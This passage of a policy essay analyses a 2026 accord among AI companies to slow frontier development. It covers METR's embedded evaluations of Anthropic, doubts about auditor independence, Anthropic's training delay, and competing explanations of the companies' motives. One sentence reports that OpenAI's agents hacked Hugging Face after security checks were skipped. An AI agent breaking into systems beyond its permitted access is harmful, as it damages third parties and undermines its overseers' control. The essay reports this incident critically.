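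In the same November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if its rivals did. He may have meant a long or general halt, while the June essay allowed for a temporary one. Either way, Anthropic was now asking for slower development and no longer emphasised a pause.

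### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models during the autumn. The accord allowed this because it sets no limit on releases, and Amodei had said that pacing would not stop progress. The better evidence of restraint is what the companies delayed and what they let outsiders see.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company linked this to its September promise and to the accord, and said it was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

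METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By publicly questioning whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold, METR was doing what Amodei said embedded evaluators were for.

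The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how difficult it is to verify restraint. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which rivals would need to know to judge whether the company was slowing down. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

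Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing its research methods could speed up the race. But its rivals then have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Those conclusions alone could still be enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a year of undetected cheating could give a firm a six-month lead. If an evaluator's report exposed the cheating within a month, the lead would be only about two weeks.

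Some critics doubt that METR can play this part. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Its November review shows that it is willing to disagree in public, but not what would happen if it advised against a profitable release. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that evaluation methods are also struggling to keep up with the systems.

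On 30 November Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, which is the clearest slowdown since the accord. OpenAI had paused some of its training in the summer, before the accord. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the share sale may protect the company from some pressure to grow quickly, but it does not by itself slow the development of its models.

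OpenAI's earlier conduct is also a reason to be cautious about its promises. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

The first simple check on Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) is whether they have hired an auditor by 31 December. Who the auditor is, and what it is allowed to see and publish, will matter more than the date.

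### Restraint, avoiding regulation or protecting a lead

The companies may mean what they say. Before the September essay, hundreds of their employees had asked for ways to slow down, and Anthropic has since accepted public criticism and a delay that no law required. The case for sincerity is therefore strongest for Anthropic and weaker for companies that have so far only endorsed an essay and signed an accord without penalties.

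Developers may also be trying to avoid stricter laws. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. When Berkowitz's essay appeared, the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was calling for a forced pause. The accord gave the government something to announce without creating any legal duties.

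The timing doesn't fully support this explanation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a shared body to test models before release, after Hassabis proposed one in July. Amodei also asked for more regulation after the elections. His November essay proposed a federal law with required risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. As quoted by Mowshowitz, he also wrote that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A company that only wanted to avoid harsher law would be unlikely to ask for this. The other five signatories may still have had that motive.

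The third possibility is that the leading company proposes a slowdown to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. If Anthropic is three months ahead at full speed and everyone slows to half speed, a rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's present level, so Anthropic can sell the better product for twice as long. Sacks had made a similar charge.

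But companies that are behind also have a selfish reason to support a slowdown if it holds back the leader more than it holds them back. That could explain why Musk and Altman agreed so quickly. Anthropic's delay in November applied only to Anthropic. If its rivals don't slow down, a six-week delay could erase almost half of a three-month lead. A company that only wanted to protect its position would have waited for a rule that bound everyone.

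These motives can exist together, even in one person, so the companies' statements will not settle the matter. How they behave when restraint puts them at a disadvantage will be more informative. If a rival releases a stronger model in January and Anthropic still extends its delay because its safety work is unfinished, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. If the signatories lobby against a law that would make the accord's commitments compulsory, they probably signed it to avoid regulation.

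The details of any speed limit would also help show whether a leading company is willing to give up some of its advantage. It would do so by accepting a limit on only the most advanced companies, but not by insisting that everyone slow down equally. The auditors could provide evidence sooner. If one finds a serious problem shortly before a planned release, the company must either delay the model or overrule the auditor, and outsiders will learn which it chose only if the auditor is free to tell them.
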